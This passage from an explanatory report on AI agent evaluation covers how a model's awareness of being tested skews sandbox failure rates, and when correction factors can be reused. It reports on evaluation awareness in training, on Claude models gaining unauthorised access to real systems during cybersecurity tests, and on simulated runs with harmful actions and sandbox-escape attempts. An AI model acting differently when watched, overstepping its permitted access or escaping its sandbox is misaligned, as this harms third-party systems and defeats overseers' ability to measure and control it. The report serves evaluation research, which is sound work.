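All four quantities depend on the model as much as on the sandbox. Suppose the refund shop compares its current agent with two possible successors. All three fail in 4 of 1,000 uses when they don't classify the use as a test, and none ever classifies a real customer as a test.

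| Agent | Sandbox runs taken for tests | Failures per 1,000 in suspected tests | Sandbox rate per 1,000 | Real rate per 1,000 | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Successor A | 90% | 1 | 1.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Successor B | 90% | 10 | 9.4 | 4 | 0.4 |

Successor A behaves exactly like the current agent except that it is better at spotting tests, so it appears to fail less than half as often in the sandbox. If the shop applied the current agent's multiplier, it would forecast 1.5 failures per 1,000, which is too low by a factor of 2.6. Successor B treats tests as a game without consequences, so the same multiplier would push its forecast further in the wrong direction.

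Such differences can arise between versions of a single model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* followed Olmo3-32B, an open model, through its training. The share of answers with any sign of stated awareness was 0.9% in the base model, 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after training on preferences and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Feng and colleagues also found a sharp rise in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer that continues training after calibrating γ on an early version may need a new value before release.

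Replay avoids most of this problem, even if we don't know how awareness affects behaviour. For GPT-5.2, a_s − a_d is about 0.94 in conventional tests, so the error includes nearly the full difference between r_n and r_t. In replay, a_s − a_d is about −0.003. If r_n and r_t differ by 3 failures per 1,000, awareness shifts the sandbox rate by 2.8 per 1,000 in a conventional test and by less than 0.01 per 1,000 in replay. These estimates assume that labels assigned afterwards show what the model recognised at the time, and that suspicion is not concentrated in the conversations where failures occur.

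Replay does not help with the high-stakes tasks that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes, which may be enough on their own to reveal that a model is being tested. If nobody has yet given a model such a task in real use, there are no conversations to replay.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

The opposite mistake has already caused harm. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. This corresponds to a high value of a_d in the equation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from a separate one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately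 given the model internet access.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably reasonable grounds to think that everything they reached was part of the exercise. The September assessment concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning by discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

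Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from points in their original transcripts with altered evidence, and the two models responded to different changes. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the target in 69% of unmodified reruns, 67% of those with added evidence that the company was real, 23% of those with a notice forbidding access, and none of those with an explicit instruction not to proceed. A sandbox with unrealistic descriptions of its targets would distort Mythos 5's behaviour only slightly, while one that left permission unclear would greatly distort Opus 4.7's.

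A single real outcome can also mislead. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from an internal research model that had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic then re-created the circumstances in a simulation. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another set of simulated tasks, which a model could complete only by probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the rates of attempted escape were 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had similar rates in the first test but different rates in the second, so no single multiplier could correct both sets of results.

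These percentages are not deployment failure rates, and Anthropic advises caution in reading them. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour, and nobody knows how often the circumstances that produce it, such as an impossible task with unclear limits, arise in real use. The models that concluded they were in a simulation were also correct in this case. Anthropic adds on its Alignment Science blog that differences between models in such audits may partly reflect which version of a scenario the auditors happened to find.

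The first review found that six of 141,006 real test runs had led to unauthorised access, or about 4 per 100,000. Dividing this rate by 82% would not give a usable correction, because the re-creation deliberately set up circumstances that were rare among the original runs.

### Conditions for reusing a correction

A developer can justify applying an old correction to a new system if the following conditions hold:

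1. The definition of failure, the grader and the sandbox software are the same as when the developer measured the correction. After a change to any of them, the developer has to measure it again.
2. The developer knows what causes the error, and the new system will encounter that cause in the same way. A slow lamp satisfies this for any agent that checks it after the same delay.
3. Several earlier systems needed a similar correction. One calibration pair cannot show how much γ varies, and in the replay data a correction that had been needed once was usually wrong the next time.
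4. Each earlier value rests on enough failures. With fewer than about eight real ones, chance alone can make it wrong by more than a factor of two.
5. The inputs have not shifted, or the correction leaves their effect out. Comparing two models on the same recent conversations does this. Carrying over a whole forecast error does not.
6. The new system recognises tests about as often as its predecessors did and responds to them similarly, or else the sandbox arouses no more suspicion than real use does.
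7. The new system has no important new abilities or tools. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning the things a model is able to do in its surroundings.
8. The developer has fixed the correction in advance, tried it on at least one release that played no part in estimating it, and found that it beat the uncorrected forecast.

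Few corrections will meet all eight, and corrections for the most serious failures are the least likely to, because those failures rarely produce eight cases. But evaluators can often reuse the measured cause of an error instead of the correction itself. In the earlier example, payment timeouts in 0.5% of conversations led to 3 double refunds per 1,000, which the sandbox never showed. Suppose the next agent checks whether a refund has gone through before trying again, and pays twice after only 10% of timeouts. The correction should now add 0.5 double refunds per 1,000 conversations, so reusing the old value would overstate these failures sixfold. The timeout rate depends on the payment system, which hasn't changed. If the shop simulates timeouts in 0.5% of sandbox conversations, it can measure how the new agent responds instead of assuming that it will respond like the old one.
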